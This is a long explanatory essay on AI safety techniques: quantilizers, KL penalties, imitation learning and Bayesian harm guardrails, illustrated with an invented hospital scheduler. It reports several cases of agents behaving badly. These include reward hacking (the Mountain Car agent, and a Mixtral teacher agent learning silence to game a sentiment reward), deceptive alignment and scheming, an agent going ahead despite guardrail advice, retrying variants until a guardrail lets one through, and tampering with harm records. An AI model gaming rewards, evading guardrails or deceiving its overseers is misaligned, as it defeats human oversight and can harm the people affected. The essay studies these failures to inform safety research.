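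Conditioning on success also limits the growth of harm, but the limit depends on the goal. When the goal was to empty the waiting list tonight, the conditioned scheduler struck patients off 95% of the time. The quantilizer uses only the ranking of the actions, which this goal does not change, so it would still strike patients off 1% of the time.

### What the bound needs

The designer has to choose q, and the hospital example shows why this is difficult.

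| q (invented example) | Success | Serious harm | Bound on harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.0031 | 0.0031 |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.0052 | 0.0062 |
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.019 | 0.031 |
| 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.099 | 0.31 |
| 0.001 | 0.99 | 0.90 | above 1 |

Reducing q from 0.1 to 0.01 adds less than four percentage points of success but multiplies the harm by five. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which discusses agents that are part of the world they reason about, compares q to a knob that seems to improve performance while raising the risk, until the system fails, possibly without warning.

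*Embedded Agency* also raises the question of where a trusted base policy would come from. If the hospital's administrators struck patients off one day in ten, that action alone would fill the top tenth, and the 0.1-quantilizer would choose it every time. The bound would still hold, at 0.92, but would be useless.

A base policy can also look safe because hidden benefits cancel out hidden harms. Suppose half of ordinary actions have an unnoticed benefit of a million units and the other half do a million units of unnoticed harm. The average is zero, but a quantilizer that happens to favour the second half could do nearly a million units of harm per action. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that a quantilizer gives the best guaranteed performance if there is a limit on how good the effects missing from the stated goal can be. If those effects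 can be arbitrarily good or bad, only pure imitation has any guarantee.

An agent could also hand its work to a more dangerous one. According to MIRI, a quantilizer can avoid this if delegating to a maximiser would be bizarre under the base policy. *Embedded Agency* replies, in effect, that a quantilizer has no special reason to build other quantilizers when it improves itself or creates new agents. The risk depends largely on how often people ordinarily delegate to maximisers. If, on 2% of days, administrators bought scheduling software that maximises its score, and that option ranked near the top, a 0.1-quantilizer could buy it up to 20% of the time.

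Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks where the stated reward differed from the intended one. In Mountain Car, for example, the stated reward was for being far to the right, and an agent trained to maximise it stayed on a hill instead of going to the finish line. The quantilizers, which learned from recordings of people playing, earned more of the intended reward than the maximisers on all three tasks. But only one setting, q = 0.01 in the hopping-robot task, did substantially better than plain imitation. In Mountain Car and a pinball game, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation, although pinball was the only task where a theoretical guarantee applied. The results are weak evidence about harder tasks, because the quantilizers were neural networks that only approximated quantilization and each setting had only five training runs.

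### Many decisions

The bound covers one decision. When the scheduler chooses again every morning, the result depends on how the harms combine.

If the harms simply add up, the factor of 1/q stays the same. Over a year, the hospital's base policy would produce about 1.1 incidents of serious harm on average. The 0.1-quantilizer would produce 6.9, which is below the bound of 11.3. Running the scheduler in 1,000 hospitals would multiply all three figures by 1,000.

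But some harms come from a combination of choices. Suppose that re-triaging on ten days in a row is disastrous, because patients whose cancers grow slowly never reach the front of the queue. Administrators who choose independently each day would do this in about one in 11 billion ten-day periods. The quantilizer re-triages on 99% of days, so it would do this in about 90% of ten-day periods. It is ten times as likely as the administrators to re-triage on any given day, which makes the whole sequence 10¹⁰ times as likely. In general, n separate decisions can multiply the risk by up to (1/q)ⁿ. The same applies to n copies of the scheduler if the harm comes from all of them doing the same thing at once.

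The scaffold can restore the original bound by ranking complete ten-day plans and sampling from the top tenth. No plan then becomes more than ten times as likely as it is under ordinary behaviour. But this gives up much of the benefit, because even the best tenth of ordinary ten-day plans include many days on which administrators do nothing. The daily success rate would fall from 0.60 to about a third, or to about a quarter with 100-day plans. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) adapts quantilization to agents that learn over many steps, but leaves open how such an agent could set its own threshold.

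### Taking the best of n samples

*Best-of-n sampling* from the base policy has a similar guarantee. An action can be chosen only if it is drawn at least once, and the probability of that is at most n × p(a), so expected harm is at most n times the base policy's. With ten draws, the hospital scheduler succeeds with probability 0.53 and causes serious harm with probability 0.016. With 100 draws, these probabilities rise to 0.64 and 0.095.

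Researchers often measure how far such a policy has moved by its KL divergence from the base policy. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives an upper limit of

log n − (n − 1)/n.

For ten draws the limit is 1.40, and the scheduler's actual divergence is 1.24. The gap is much larger with 10,000 draws, where the limit is 8.2 but the scheduler's divergence can't exceed 6.9, the value it would have if it always struck patients off. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proposes a closer estimate that uses the base probability of the winning answer.

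A softer version picks one of the n candidates at random, with weights of exp(score/λ). As n grows, it approaches a policy proportional to p(a) exp(score/λ). *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that the divergence from this policy shrinks in proportion to 1/n. For scores between 0 and 1, its bound on this divergence falls below 0.05 with six draws if λ = 1. If λ = 0.1, which favours high scores much more strongly, getting the bound below 0.05 takes more than 100,000 draws.

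### Penalising divergence during training

Developers of language models commonly use the divergence itself as a safeguard. They take the original text predictor as the base policy and use reinforcement learning to maximise

E[reward] − β KL(π ‖ p),

where π is the new policy and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy is proportional to p(a) exp(reward/β), the same form that soft best-of-n approaches.

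This penalty is weaker than a quantilizer's limit because it applies to an average over actions. Suppose the invented scheduler's reward is its predicted success and β is 0.1. The best policy then strikes patients off 26% of the time, succeeds with probability 0.65 and causes serious harm with probability 0.24. Its divergence is 2.16 *nats* (units based on natural logarithms). The 0.1-quantilizer has a larger divergence, 2.30 nats, but causes less than a tenth as much harm. A divergence limit lets one rare action become hundreds of times as likely, provided the rest of the policy changes less.

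If the base policy gives an action zero probability, no policy with a finite divergence from the base policy can take that action. The penalty would therefore be a good safeguard if the base policy gave zero probability to everything that trusted people would never do.

### What an imitator can't rule out

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that a learned base policy can't do this. Suppose the hospital's administrators would never strike untreated patients off the list. A Bayesian predictor that has watched them for a few years can't be certain of that, so it might give the action a probability of 0.001. A policy that always strikes patients off then has a divergence of 6.9 nats from the predictor's forecast, but an infinite divergence from the administrators' actual behaviour. Training makes the predictor a good model of the administrators,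 but doesn't ensure that every policy close to the predictor is also close to them.

A quantilizer has the same weakness, since its bound is relative to the policy it samples from. If that policy is a forecast of human behaviour, the quantilizer can multiply the probability of the forecast's mistakes by up to 1/q.

Their main theorem shows how little divergence a large change of behaviour can require. The predictor, ξ, is a Solomonoff mixture, in which each hypothesis has a prior weight of 2 to the power of minus its program's length in bits. K(·) is the length of the shortest program that specifies something. Let U be the agent's utility function and E an event that has never happened before. When E happens, for any value v below the best achievable, there is a policy π worth more than v such that

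KL(π ‖ ξ) < Δ / log 2, where Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ(h)) + d.

Here ξ(h) is the probability the predictor assigned to the history h so far, and d is a small constant. The divergence covers the agent's whole remaining lifetime.

The proof resembles the winter example, in which 200 summer records couldn't rule out a danger specific to winter. For any hypothesis about how the administrators behave, there is another that agrees with it until E, say the hospital's first flood, and from then on predicts actions that maximise U. The second hypothesis's program is Δ bits longer, so it starts with at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the first. The two make identical predictions until the flood, so no amount of data from before then changes that ratio. When the flood comes, the predictor assigns at least a 2^−Δ share of its probability to the maximising behaviour. An agent that switches to this behaviour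 departs from the predictor's forecast once, when it switches, and can then continue with little further departure.

More training data barely helps. It leaves fewer simple events that have never occurred, which increases K(E), but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which still encounter new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

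Another measure of distance would not solve the problem. Cohen and colleagues show that if the agent has a limit on *total variation*, roughly the amount of probability it can move, it makes only utility-maximising actions more likely. In the hospital, an agent with a limit of 0.1 would move a tenth of the base policy's probability to striking patients off, even with a perfect model of the administrators.

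### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues then looked for the same effect in a real language model. The Mixtral-8x7B base model wrote a student's half of a conversation, and an agent trained from the same model wrote the teacher's half. After each student reply, a small sentiment model scored how positive the reply was from 0 to 1, and this score was the agent's reward. Each conversation was 256 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and the agent had a fixed total divergence budget of 10 or 20 nats.

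The agents learned to say nothing. An empty teacher's message tended to draw an empty reply, which counted as neutral and earned 0.5. With 20 nats, the agent spent much of its budget early on to establish the silence, which then cost little to continue. It even changed the line spacing to fit in more replies. With 10 nats it managed this only part of the time. GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts, with these results:

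| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 10-nat agent | 84.7% to 15.3% | 71.0% to 29.0% |
| Base model against 20-nat agent | 88.7% to 11.3% | 96.0% to 4.0% |
| 10-nat agent against 20-nat agent | 82.3% to 17.7% | 85.7% to 14.3% |

A budget of 10 nats lets the agent always do something that the base model does in only about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that teachers in the training data keep answering a student with silence even that often. So the agent had probably moved further from real teachers than from the model's forecast of them, as the theory predicts. Longer conversations with the same total budget had at least as large a share of empty messages, so a small divergence per token is little reassurance.

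The experiment supports only part of the argument. Mixtral isn't an exact Bayesian predictor. Silence is also a simple behaviour for reasons unrelated to its high reward, so the experiment doesn't test the claim that the best policies tend to be simple. Cohen and colleagues trained only three agents with the larger budget and four with the smaller, and they discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward.

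### An imitator that asks for help

Their alternative is to use a more cautious base policy. The agent keeps a set of the most plausible hypotheses about the trusted people and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. In an invented case, two accounts of the administrators remain plausible:

| Action | First account | Second account | Cautious base policy |
|---|---|---|---|
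| Do nothing | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Extra clinic | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Re-triage | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Strike patients off | 0 | 0.03 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 0.90, and the remaining 0.10 is the probability that the imitator asks a person what to do. If the true account is in the set, the cautious policy never gives an action more probability than the trusted people would. Limiting the agent's divergence from this policy is then at least as strict as applying the same limit to its divergence from the people, and the agent still cannot do anything they would never do. By including less plausible accounts, the designer can make the set as likely as desired to always contain the true one, provided the agent considered it at the start.

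An agent that includes more hypotheses has to ask for help more often. Earlier work proved that the cubes of its probabilities of asking have a finite sum over all time, but this still allows many requests. If the probability fell as 1/√t, where t counts decisions, then after 10,000 decisions the agent would still ask 1% of the time and would have made about 200 requests.

Nobody knows how to build this imitator at a practical scale. Several separately trained models could be used in place of the set of hypotheses, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this where catastrophe is possible, unless a strong argument shows that the models cover all the relevant possibilities. They also accept that staying close to human behaviour could limit how far an agent surpasses people.

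### When errors have heavy tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) found a different weakness that depends on the size of the errors in the reward. The reward is U = V + X, where V is the true value of an outcome and X is the error. An error is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential as the value grows.

Suppose the probability of an error above t is 1/t³ under the base policy. Raising the probability of an error above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1% adds about 10 or more to the expected reward, with a divergence of 0.15 nats. A policy can get the same gain with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats by raising the probability of an error above a million to one in 100,000. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed errors a policy can reach any expected reward with a divergence as close to zero as desired,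 while the true value stays about the same as the base policy's. If the probability of an error above t were e^−t instead, the first change would require a divergence of almost 10 nats, and getting the same gain from more extreme errors would not reduce it.

They also prove that if X and V are independent and have light tails, and V has no upper limit, weakening the penalty eventually raises the true value without limit. With slightly stronger assumptions about the tails, the same contrast holds for an agent that conditions on a reward above some threshold.

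They tested which case applies in practice by examining two publicly available reward models, using 30,000 random sequences and 16,000 sequences written by a language model. The rewards looked light-tailed, although one set of results was ambiguous. They also searched for inputs with unusually high rewards. Using the highest-reward input they found 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of divergence from ordinary behaviour and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. A better search might still find extreme errors.

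Light-tailed errors don't guarantee a good result, because errors often depend on the quality of the answer. If a reward model rates excellent and terrible answers perfectly but makes large errors about mediocre ones, strong optimisation will select mediocre answers. Kwa and colleagues think some form of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw quality fall with further optimisation.

A limit on the reward prevents the heavy-tail problem. The scheduler already has one, since a probability of success can't exceed 1. But a limit can distort other goals. For example, a trading agent with capped rewards would ignore the difference between a large loss and a ruinous one. A limit also doesn't prevent the problem that Cohen and colleagues describe, because their theorem already assumes a utility between 0 and 1.

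### Imitation without a goal

Without any optimisation, the agent samples its actions from its forecast of human behaviour. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue that even a very advanced imitator would probably not cause human extinction. They respond to six arguments for the opposite view, made between 2008 and 2023. They say most of these describe how a subroutine inside the imitator could come to control it. For example, Hubinger and colleagues (2019) argue that training could produce deceptive alignment, in which a system with its own goal imitates people only while this serves that goal.

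This position is compatible with the 2024 theorem, which Hutter and Cohen also helped to prove. An imitator may give a small probability to conduct that no person would choose, but it does not search for such conduct. If that probability is one in a billion per decision, an imitator would act this way about once in a billion decisions, whereas an optimiser with a budget of 21 nats could make it certain. A million copies of the imitator, each making 1,000 decisions a day, would still produce about one such action daily, though most of these actions would probably be harmless.

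There is also little evidence about how people would act with powers no person has ever had. If an imitator became far more capable than any individual, an accurate forecast of human behaviour might include attempts to dominate others. This is less worrying if many imitators exist and none gains such power suddenly. The safety case also doesn't cover models that developers have further trained with reinforcement learning. In the hospital, an imitator would be no better at reducing waits than the administrators it copies.

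## Checking each action for harm

The 0.1-quantilizer removes patients from the waiting list 1% of the time, although the predictor would assign this action a 0.90 probability of serious harm if the scaffold queried it. A scaffold that does query the predictor about harm can either make safety part of the goal or reject any action whose predicted harm is too high.

### Adding safety to the goal

Bengio's agentic question to 80,000 Hours was about an action achieving both the user's goal and a safety goal. A scaffold that samples its actions can condition on the same combination. If success and harm are independent once the action is known, then

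p(a | G, not H) ∝ p(a) P(G | do(a)) [1 − P(H | do(a))].

In the invented hospital, this lowers the probability of serious harm from 0.0083 to 0.0045. The new factor is the probability that the action turns out harmless, so each action loses weight only in proportion to its danger. Striking patients off keeps 10% of its weight, while re-triage keeps 99% and now accounts for most of the remaining risk.

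The weakness is clearer with the harder goal of emptying the waiting list tonight. Conditioning on success led the scheduler to strike patients off 95% of the time. Adding "and no harm" reduced this only to 67%, and the probability of serious harm was still 0.60. The scaffold bases its choice on what administrators did on days when the list was emptied and nobody was hurt. On most of those days they struck patients off and were lucky, and the scheduler can't rely on the same luck when it copies them.

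Another fault of maximising the combined probability is that it treats serious harm as no worse than a failure to cut waiting times. In this example it selects re-triage, at 0.594, over striking patients off, at 0.099. But suppose the scheduler could also cancel all follow-up appointments, with a 0.95 probability of success and a 0.30 probability of serious harm. The combined probability would be 0.665, so the scaffold would cancel the appointments instead of re-triaging.

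A threshold avoids both faults. If the scaffold first removes every action with a predicted harm above 0.05, it can't cancel the appointments or strike patients off, whatever the goal. If the goal is to empty the list tonight, the probability of serious harm falls to about 0.005, and the scheduler almost certainly fails to empty it. With the original goal, the probability falls only from 0.0045 to 0.0041, because re-triage passes the check.

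### A limit on the increase in risk

In their 2026 paper on the Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues limit the increase in risk rather than the risk itself. They measure this increase in *log-odds*, defined as log[p/(1 − p)] for a probability p. The guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the predicted log-odds of H by at least α compared with abstaining. The rule is about releasing answers, but it also applies to the hospital if doing nothing counts as abstaining.

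| Action (invented example) | P(H \| do(a)) | Rise in log-odds | α = 3 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra clinic | 0.002 | 0.69 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Re-triage | 0.01 | 2.31 | Allowed | Blocked |
| Strike patients off | 0.90 | 9.10 | Blocked | Blocked |

Raising the log-odds by α multiplies the odds by e^α, so α = 3 lets the odds rise up to about 20 times and α = 1 up to about 2.7 times. Since doing nothing carries a risk of 0.001, these settings limit an action's risk to about 0.02 and 0.0027, respectively. Bengio and colleagues want α low enough to leave room for errors in the estimates.

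The right value of α also depends on how the designer words H. When H is the broad statement that somebody in the hospital suffers serious harm, its probability was 0.98 with no action and 0.998 after striking patients off. That is a rise of 2.3 in log-odds, so α = 3 would allow the action. The same α easily blocks it when H covers only harm from the scheduling.

### When an average hides a warning

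Both checks rely on a single weighted average of the harm probabilities under every account of the world that the predictor considers. Suppose the scheduler proposes sending some patients home a day early. Under accounts with a total weight of 0.95, this causes no harm, but under one with a weight of 0.05, it causes serious harm with probability 0.8. The average is 0.04, which passes a limit of 0.05. If the account with a weight of 0.05 is true, the actual risk is 0.8, or 16 times the limit.

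Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, looked for a check that would hold whichever account is true. They compare the accounts, which they call theories, to a committee of wise people who each hold a theory that fits the data. One member is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote could overrule that member, but the committee's highest forecast of harm is always at least as high as the correct one. Because some theories are more plausible than others, the check should look for a theory that is both alarming and credible.

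Their results assume that the predictor knows the exact posterior, that it considers a countable set of theories (one that could be written as a list, even an endless one), and that the true theory starts with a probability above zero. In the simpler case, the observations are also independent draws from one fixed distribution, and no two theories describe the same distribution. The true theory then eventually has the highest weight and keeps it. From that point on, the scaffold can search for the theory with the largest value of

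weight × predicted probability of harm.

The chosen theory's predicted probability of harm is at least as high as the true probability. Its weight times its predicted probability is at least as large as the same product for the true theory, and its weight is no larger, so its predicted probability must be at least as high.

In the example, the search finds the theory with weight 0.05, returns 0.8 and blocks the early discharges. But the theorem doesn't specify when the guarantee starts to hold, and before then the search can be less cautious than the average. Suppose the main theory predicted harm with probability 0.045 instead of zero. Its weight times this probability would be 0.043, just above the other theory's 0.040. The check would then return 0.045 and allow the action, although the average of 0.083 would block it.

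An agent's choices affect what it observes, so its records are not independent draws, and the true theory may never have the most weight. But with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's weight never falls below δ times its starting value. The scaffold can therefore keep a list of credible theories. It ranks the theories by weight and lists each one whose weight is at least a fraction ε of the combined weight of itself and all theories ranked above it. If ε is less than δ times the true theory's starting weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is always on the list. The highest harm probability that any listed theory gives for an action is then at least the true one, for every action and at every step.

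If the true theory starts with a weight of 0.1 and δ is 0.05, ε has to be below 0.005. The worrying theory about early discharge has a share of 0.05, which is above ε, so it is included in the list and the scaffold blocks the action. If the true theory starts with a weight of one in a million, ε has to be below 0.00000005, and the list may include some very strange theories. Designers don't know the true theory's starting weight, so they can't tell whether their ε is small enough.

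The guarantee also fails if the true theory isn't in the set. The paper gives an example that amounts to predicting a fair coin with only two theories, such as that it lands heads 70% of the time and that it does so 30% of the time. The predictor's belief keeps swinging between the two, coming arbitrarily close to certainty in each infinitely often.

The data may not distinguish harm from a record of harm. One theory might define H as harm occurring and another as somebody recording it. Both make the same predictions as long as the records are accurate, so accurate records can't favour the first theory. If the records ever become false, the data will favour the second. A cautious list can include both theories from the start. If the first theory also counts tampering with the records as harm, the scaffold has a reason to block the first attempt to tamper with them.

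### The exploding slot machine

The 2024 paper tests these checks on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has ten features that are either on or off, and its average payout is the number of active features that appear on a hidden list. Individual payouts vary around this average. If a payout exceeds a limit, the machine explodes and the game ends. The limit is about what the best arm pays on average in a typical game, so the most rewarding arms are also the most dangerous. The game also ends after 25 pulls or if the check rejects every arm.

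Bengio and colleagues compared several checks over 10,000 games, with different limits on the risk of each pull:

- A check that knew the hidden list allowed almost no explosions under strict limits, but many when the limit was 0.1. This is what arithmetic would suggest, since 25 pulls with a risk of 0.1 each would cause an explosion with probability 1 − 0.9²⁵, or 0.93.
- A check based on the average also prevented explosions under strict limits and allowed many under loose ones. The agent generally earned less than with the check that knew the list.
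- The check based on a list of credible theories depended heavily on ε. When ε was close to zero, it rejected almost every pull, so the agent rarely exploded and earned little. When ε was close to 1, it rejected few pulls and explosions were frequent.

For values of ε in between, the cautious check performed about as well as the average, sometimes with more explosions and less reward, and sometimes the opposite. The guarantee is little help at these settings. There are 1,024 possible hidden lists, all equally likely at first, so a 95% guarantee requires an ε below 0.00005, and the check rejected nearly everything when ε was that close to zero. With a large ε, the check usually underestimated the risk of pulls with a 0.5 probability of causing an explosion.

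The game is also easier than any real use would be, because the truth is always among the theories and a computer can calculate the posterior exactly. The trade-off between safety and usefulness was steep even under these conditions.

### An agent that assumes the worst

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, had already built similar caution into the agent. Their agent ranks its models of the world by weight and keeps the top ones until their combined weight reaches a share β of the total, such as 95%. It scores each plan by the lowest expected reward under any of the models it kept, then follows the plan with the highest score.

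Such an agent has little reason to try anything new, so it has a mentor, either a person or a policy known to be safe. The mentor chooses the action if, based on the agent's beliefs, the mentor could do much better, or if even the best plan has a worst-case value of zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of asking for help approaches zero.

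The safety theorem doesn't require anyone to define harm. For any event E that has never happened and that a program could detect within certain limits on time and memory, the agent will probably never be the first to cause E if β is close enough to 1. The proof uses a device that also appears in the 2024 theorem about imitators, but here it supports safety. Alongside the true model of the world, there is a second model that makes the same predictions until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Data from before E can't distinguish the two. If β is high enough to keep the second model among the agent's models, any plan that immediately causes E has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses something else or defers to the mentor.

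The probability that this protection fails is at most

(1 − β) / (c × w),

where w is the starting weight of the true model and c is the twin's starting weight divided by w. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.001, a 95% assurance requires β = 0.9999995. Letting the mentor act alone for a while first can raise w considerably. Nobody can run the agent itself except with very simple sets of models.

The theorem applies to good events as well as bad ones, so a very pessimistic scheduler would also avoid being the first to try a useful new kind of clinic. The theorem offers no protection against kinds of harm that have happened before, such as striking patients off, which the invented hospital's administrators have occasionally done.

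### Small risks that add up

A limit on the risk of each action doesn't limit the total risk. If 1,000 independent actions each carry a risk of 0.001, the probability that at least one causes harm is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. Keeping that probability below 1% would require a limit of about 0.00001 per action.

Lasting changes are harder to catch because each new action is compared with a baseline that already includes the earlier ones. Suppose the scheduler transfers one nurse a day out of the emergency department, and each transfer doubles the odds of a fatal delay that month. Each transfer raises the log-odds by 0.69 compared with making no transfer that day, so a guardrail with α = 1 allows it. Ten transfers raise the risk from 0.001 to 0.51.

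Bengio and colleagues therefore set a second threshold, A_safe, for the whole period of use. It limits the total rise in log-odds compared with abstaining throughout. For the ten transfers, that rise is 6.9. They acknowledge that checking each answer doesn't guarantee a total below A_safe, because many individually acceptable answers could add up to a large effect. Somebody has to check or assume separately that the total stays below A_safe, for each harm and each way of using the system.

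One approach is a *risk budget*. If the number of releases is limited, the designer can divide A_safe among them, either in fixed shares or by keeping a running account. The 2026 paper leaves the details to future work. In a simple version for the hospital, a manager allows an average of one extra incident of serious harm a year compared with doing nothing. A clinic day uses 0.001 of this budget and a re-triage day uses 0.009, so the scheduler can re-triage on 79 days and open the clinic on the other 286. Re-triaging every day would use 3.3 times the budget. These averages add up even if the days aren't independent, provided each estimate accounts for what the scheduler has already done.

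Designers can also split the allowed probability of harm among its possible causes. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes part of a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, for an AI agent at a company called RobotCorp. The probability of harm without human malice must be below 1 in 20,000. Half of that, 1 in 40,000, is allotted to mistakes and half to scheming, in which an agent secretly works against the people it serves. The two limits can be added even if the causes are related, because the chance of either harm can't exceed the sum of their separate chances. Showing that a system meets such a limit is much harder than setting one.

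### What happens after a block

Blocking an action can itself be risky, depending on what happens instead, so Bengio and colleagues say that an agent needs a conservative default action or policy.

Suppose a flu epidemic raises the risk from doing nothing to 0.35, because patients go untreated. A fixed limit of 0.05 might block every other action and leave the hospital with that risk. The relative rule can instead allow a dangerous action because doing nothing is also dangerous. Starting from 0.35, striking patients off raises the log-odds by only 2.8, so a guardrail with α = 3 allows it.

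The designer could choose a better default, such as the extra clinic. If the clinic's risk during the epidemic is 0.10, striking patients off raises the log-odds by 4.4 compared with the clinic, so the guardrail blocks it again. But somebody has to notice that circumstances have changed, or the scaffold has to choose the action with the lowest predicted harm as the default each time.

Another default is to hand the decision to a person. Cohen and Hutter's mentor chooses the action rather than just approving or rejecting the agent's proposal. They point out that people may not recognise a dangerous sequence of actions, even one they would never have chosen themselves. For example, a hospital administrator who would never choose to empty the emergency department might still approve ten separate transfers that together empty it.

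A system can also have options between acting and doing nothing. *SAGE* (2026), a design for checking the answers of generative AI models, has five possible responses: a normal answer, a limited safe answer, a refusal that directs the user elsewhere, an internal review, and an incident procedure that requires outside authorisation. It estimates the risk of each response as its worst expected loss over a set of plausible posteriors, much as the cautious search over theories does.

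In *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for computer-use agents, the guardrail returns a brief explanation when it blocks an action, and the agent proposes another from the same situation. This lets useful work continue, but each new proposal is another chance for the guardrail to make a mistake. If it wrongly allows 1% of dangerous proposals and its errors are independent, an agent that keeps proposing dangerous variations has a 39% chance of getting one through within 50 attempts.

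Retries also make guardrails harder to evaluate. Ray (2026) argues in *What Can Be Enforced?* that once blocking changes what an agent proposes next, tests on a fixed set of actions may not reveal the real balance between missed dangers and false alarms, and records of the agent working without a guardrail may not either. So researchers have to test the agent and guardrail together.

Even a correct "no risk" forecast can mislead an agent. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) describes an agent handling an appeal to restore a video. The guardrail gave the agent's planned action a risk score of zero and advised the agent to generate its own safer next action. The agent concluded that it had met all the procedural conditions and went ahead with the original plan. This is a single case, and the guardrail only gave advice. Still, a low harm estimate is not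 evidence that an action is authorised or meets its other requirements, so the scaffold should check those separately.

### Putting harm into words

Every check depends on how harm (H) is defined. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that many safe-by-design proposals require a mathematical formula for harm, which he considers essentially impossible to write for anything involving people and society. In his approach, designers describe the harm in ordinary language and the predictor assigns probabilities to the possible interpretations. If an action is harmful under some of them, the estimated probability of harm rises above zero and the guardrail will probably reject the action.

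Whether the check blocks an action can depend on the weights given to different readings of "serious harm". Suppose it is unclear whether the term includes months of avoidable pain. Re-triage causes serious harm with probability 0.01 on the narrow reading and 0.30 on the broad one. If the broad reading has a weight of 0.2, the average is 0.068 and a limit of 0.05 blocks re-triage. If its weight is 0.1, the average is 0.039 and re-triage passes. The scaffold could apply the cautious search here too, treating each reading as part of a theory. It would then use 0.30 in both cases and block re-triage.

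Spreading belief over interpretations helps when a description is ambiguous, but not when it clearly leaves something out, as when H covered patients on the waiting list but not those in another hospital's maternity ward. Bengio and colleagues call the choice of harmful event a very difficult normative question that they don't resolve, and say that a definition able to withstand optimisation pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They argue that H doesn't have to be perfect, because they use it only in the guardrail and in their analysis. That is a fair point about their predictor, which nobody trains to avoid H, but it is less reassuring for an agent that searches for successful plans, since the search can find harmful plans that H doesn't cover.

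Even a perfectly precise definition of harm may not allow a perfect check. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that, for language models that can produce any finite string of text, a program can block every forbidden output and allow every permitted one if and only if some algorithm can decide whether an output breaks the rules. For example, no algorithm can identify all computer programs that run forever, so a guard that blocks all of them must also block infinitely many permitted outputs. The result doesn't show how often a guardrail would make mistakes in practice, and many rules are simple enough to enforce exactly.

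### The cost of caution

Stricter checks stop useful work as well as harm. If the scheduler takes the most promising action that its guardrail allows, lowering α from 3 to 1 makes it choose the extra clinic instead of re-triage. Over 1,000 days, this would prevent about eight incidents of serious harm, but waiting times would fall on 200 fewer days. The predictor can estimate both figures, but people have to decide whether the trade-off is worthwhile.

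A guarantee against missed dangers is therefore not enough reason to use a guardrail. Ray notes that a guardrail may get this kind of statistical certificate by blocking everything. Cohen and Hutter cite experiments from 2003 in which agents that always planned for the worst possible outcome did more harm than good. Their own agent is less extreme because it ignores the least plausible models, but its safety theorem can require very high values of β, which bring many of those models back.

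More data may not solve the problem because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, some simple theories will predict harm from harmless actions and still fit any amount of data. For example, a theory might predict disaster the first time the hospital opens a clinic on a public holiday. When calculations are approximate, the optimizer's curse also makes the scaffold too careful, because a search for the most alarming theory favours theories whose danger the predictor overestimates. If 100 credible theories all put the risk at 0.02, but the predictor calculates each figure with an independent, normally distributed error of typical size 0.01, the highest figure will average about 0.045.

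The 2024 paper suggests using a mentor to demonstrate harmless behaviour. For example, an administrator who opened a few holiday clinics without incident would rule out the theory that opening them causes harm, and the scheduler could then open them too. Demonstrations are limited to actions that people are willing to try first, so they help least with actions that no person has tried.

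## Building the agent and its harm check from one honest predictor

A harm check is only as reliable as the predictor behind it. If training had given the predictor a goal of its own, it could underestimate the harm from actions that served that goal. The Scientist AI, the research programme of Bengio's nonprofit LawZero, is the fullest current proposal for avoiding this. LawZero wants to first train a predictor without goals of its own, then build an agent whose choices and harm estimates both come from that predictor.

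### "Someone claimed X" and "X is true"

A language model learns to continue text, so its answer to a question is roughly what a person would write in that context. People lie, flatter and repeat mistakes, and a model that imitates them can pick up these habits, along with human drives such as self-preservation.

Bengio and colleagues would therefore rewrite the training data so that every record is one of two kinds:

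- A *communication act* states that a named source said something, with the place and date.
- A *factual observation* states the result of a direct measurement, the output of a computer program or a proven theorem.

One example is the Flat Earth Society's claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards. The record is true as a communication act, because the society did publish the claim. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that engineers would choose the format for a whole source at a time rather than judge every sentence, and that a small percentage of errors shouldn't make much difference.

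The predictor then treats claims as evidence to explain. Whenever a record shows that somebody claimed X, the explanation must assign a probability to "X is true". A companion model, the Explainer, generates other possible causes, such as the author's motives. Suppose a hospital manager writes that a new rota has cut waiting times. If the rota had a 0.5 probability of working, and the manager would have claimed success with probability 0.9 if it worked and 0.6 if it didn't, the claim raises the probability that it worked only to 0.6. If ten colleagues copy the manager's sentence into their own reports, the copies add almost no evidence, although a model that imitates text would encounter the same claim eleven times.

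This helps only if the factual format carries over from mathematics and computing to subjects like psychology, where the data consist mostly of claims. Bengio and colleagues expect it to, because one fact can explain many claims. If a compound is toxic, that fact explains warnings in research papers, on labels and in several languages, while a model of the claims alone would need a separate explanation for each. They present this as an assumption that needs testing. If it fails, Bengio expects the predictor's probabilities to stay far from 0 and 1, which would make it less useful but not overconfident.

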